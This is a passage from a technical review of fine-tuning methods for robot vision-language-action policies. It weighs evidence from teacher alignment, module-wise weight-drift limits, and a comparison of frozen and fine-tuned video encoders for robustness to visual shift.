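The projection stays fixed because training it could lower the loss without changing the model's features. The alignment improved 12 of the 13 test scores, including all five for visual changes. The success rate under the stronger of two texture changes rose from 55% to 67%.

The teacher here was C-RADIOv3, a separate and stronger vision model than OpenVLA's original encoder, so this result doesn't prove that preserving the original features makes a policy robust. With DINOv2 as the teacher, which is much closer to what OpenVLA started with, average success under visual changes was 69%, compared with 66% for ordinary fine-tuning. With SigLIP as the teacher, it was 65%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning new features from a better teacher. The ImageNet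 classifier's accuracy after alignment supports this, because at 82.1% it was higher than before fine-tuning began.

The loss worked best when it aligned the visual tokens halfway through the language model. When Kachaev and colleagues aligned the output of the visual encoder instead, success under visual changes was 66%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that most of the damage occurs where the network combines image and instruction. If so, choosing whether to freeze or fine-tune the encoder addresses only part of the problem.

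### Limiting how far each part can drift

Huang and colleagues limit how far the weights can move from their pretrained values, with a strict limit on the visual encoders and none on the last language layers. After an ordinary training step produces weights $\tilde\theta$, their method can pull them back towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = \tilde\theta - \lambda_k\, r\,(\tilde\theta - \theta_0)$$

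Here $r$ is the fraction of the current distance from $\theta_0$ that the latest step added. If a step increases the distance from 1.00 to 1.25, then $r = 0.2$. With $\lambda_k = 1$ the pull cancels the increase, and with $\lambda_k = 0.5$ it cancels half. The pull applies only when the gradient indicates that moving back would also reduce the training loss. The strength falls in equal steps through the network's $K$ parts, from DINOv2 through SigLIP to the language model:

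$$\lambda_k = \lambda_{max}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)$$

The next table shows the measured effects of the three compromises under visual shift. The first row compares Grover and colleagues' recipe with and without its frozen encoder, and the other rows compare each method with ordinary fine-tuning. For Huang and colleagues' three models, the training column averages four tasks and the shift column averages three.

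| Method | Training conditions: without → with | Visual shift: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder beside a trainable one (OpenVLA) | 78.2% → 78.5% | 73.1% → 76.6% |
| Alignment with a teacher (OpenVLA) | – | 66% → 72% |
| Limits by module (MiniVLA-OFT) | 13.5% → 30.0% | 12.7% → 32.0% |
| Limits by module (MiniVLA-VQ) | 44.0% → 42.5% | 37.3% → 48.0% |
| Limits by module (OpenVLA-OFT) | 23.0% → 23.0% | 16.0% → 18.7% |

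MiniVLA-OFT had the largest gain, but this is the weakest evidence of improved robustness because its success in the training conditions rose almost as much. Its success rate in unseen environments was also no better than the 32.7% it reached with DINOv2 frozen. MiniVLA-VQ provides stronger evidence because its success in unseen environments rose by almost 11 points while its success in the training conditions barely changed, so better general competence doesn't explain the improvement.

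Varying the limit by module seems to matter. Using the same limit for every part of MiniVLA-OFT doubled success on the original tasks to 26.5% but reduced it in unseen environments to 6.7%. The method also requires tuning, since the best value of $\lambda_{max}$ ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 across models and benchmarks.

On a real arm, with 600 demonstrations over four tasks, the limits raised MiniVLA-OFT's average success from 40.0% to 72.5% in the training conditions and from 22.5% to 52.5% in changed ones. The share of success retained under the changes rose from 56% to 72%. Most of the changes, such as a laptop with a stiffer hinge and a block at a new height, weren't purely visual. The closest to a visual change was new cup colours in a stacking task, where the policy with limits fell from 80% to 20%. The ordinary policy never stacked the cups in either condition. These figures are rough,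 with only ten trials per task, but the method clearly did not make the policy robust to changes in colour.

### Frozen and fine-tuned video models

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, with two video models that were fully fine-tuned on the test task. The task was to name the action in short clips of people handling objects, such as pushing something from left to right. V-JEPA 2 had learned from internet video by predicting the features of hidden regions. Of the fine-tuned models, VideoMAE began as a masked autoencoder and TimeSformer started from ImageNet weights.

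V-JEPA 2 had the highest accuracy on clean clips and kept its lead under corruption (blur, snow, pixelation, noise, brightness changes and warping). It also kept its lead under three kinds of occlusion, tested separately: hiding parts of the image, freezing a run of frames, and blanking out small blocks of the video. TimeSformer lost accuracy fastest as the corruption increased, and the accuracy of both fine-tuned models collapsed under the heaviest occlusion.

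This result is consistent with the claim that fine-tuning makes features brittle, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning was the cause. The VideoMAE network was also smaller than V-JEPA 2, received 16 frames per clip instead of 64, and was pretrained with a different method. A fair test would compare V-JEPA 2 with a fine-tuned version of itself, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

Freezing the encoder didn't guarantee robustness. VideoPrism, another frozen video encoder in the same study, scored 2.7% when blanked-out blocks covered half of the clip, while the newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored 46.1%. The blocks barely changed VideoPrism's features (their cosine similarity to the clean ones was above 0.98), so stable features didn't guarantee robustness either.

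The comparison between frozen and fine-tuned models also tests recognition, not control. A recogniser can name an action correctly from coarse information about the scene, but a policy needs the positions of the gripper and the object at every step. Alrasheed and colleagues did run a planning experiment on simulated robot tasks with degraded images, in which V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, VideoPrism completed 12, and the pixel-reconstruction model VideoMAEv2 completed one. All the encoders were frozen, so the experiment shows that the choice of frozen encoder matters a great deal for planning, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have helped or hurt.
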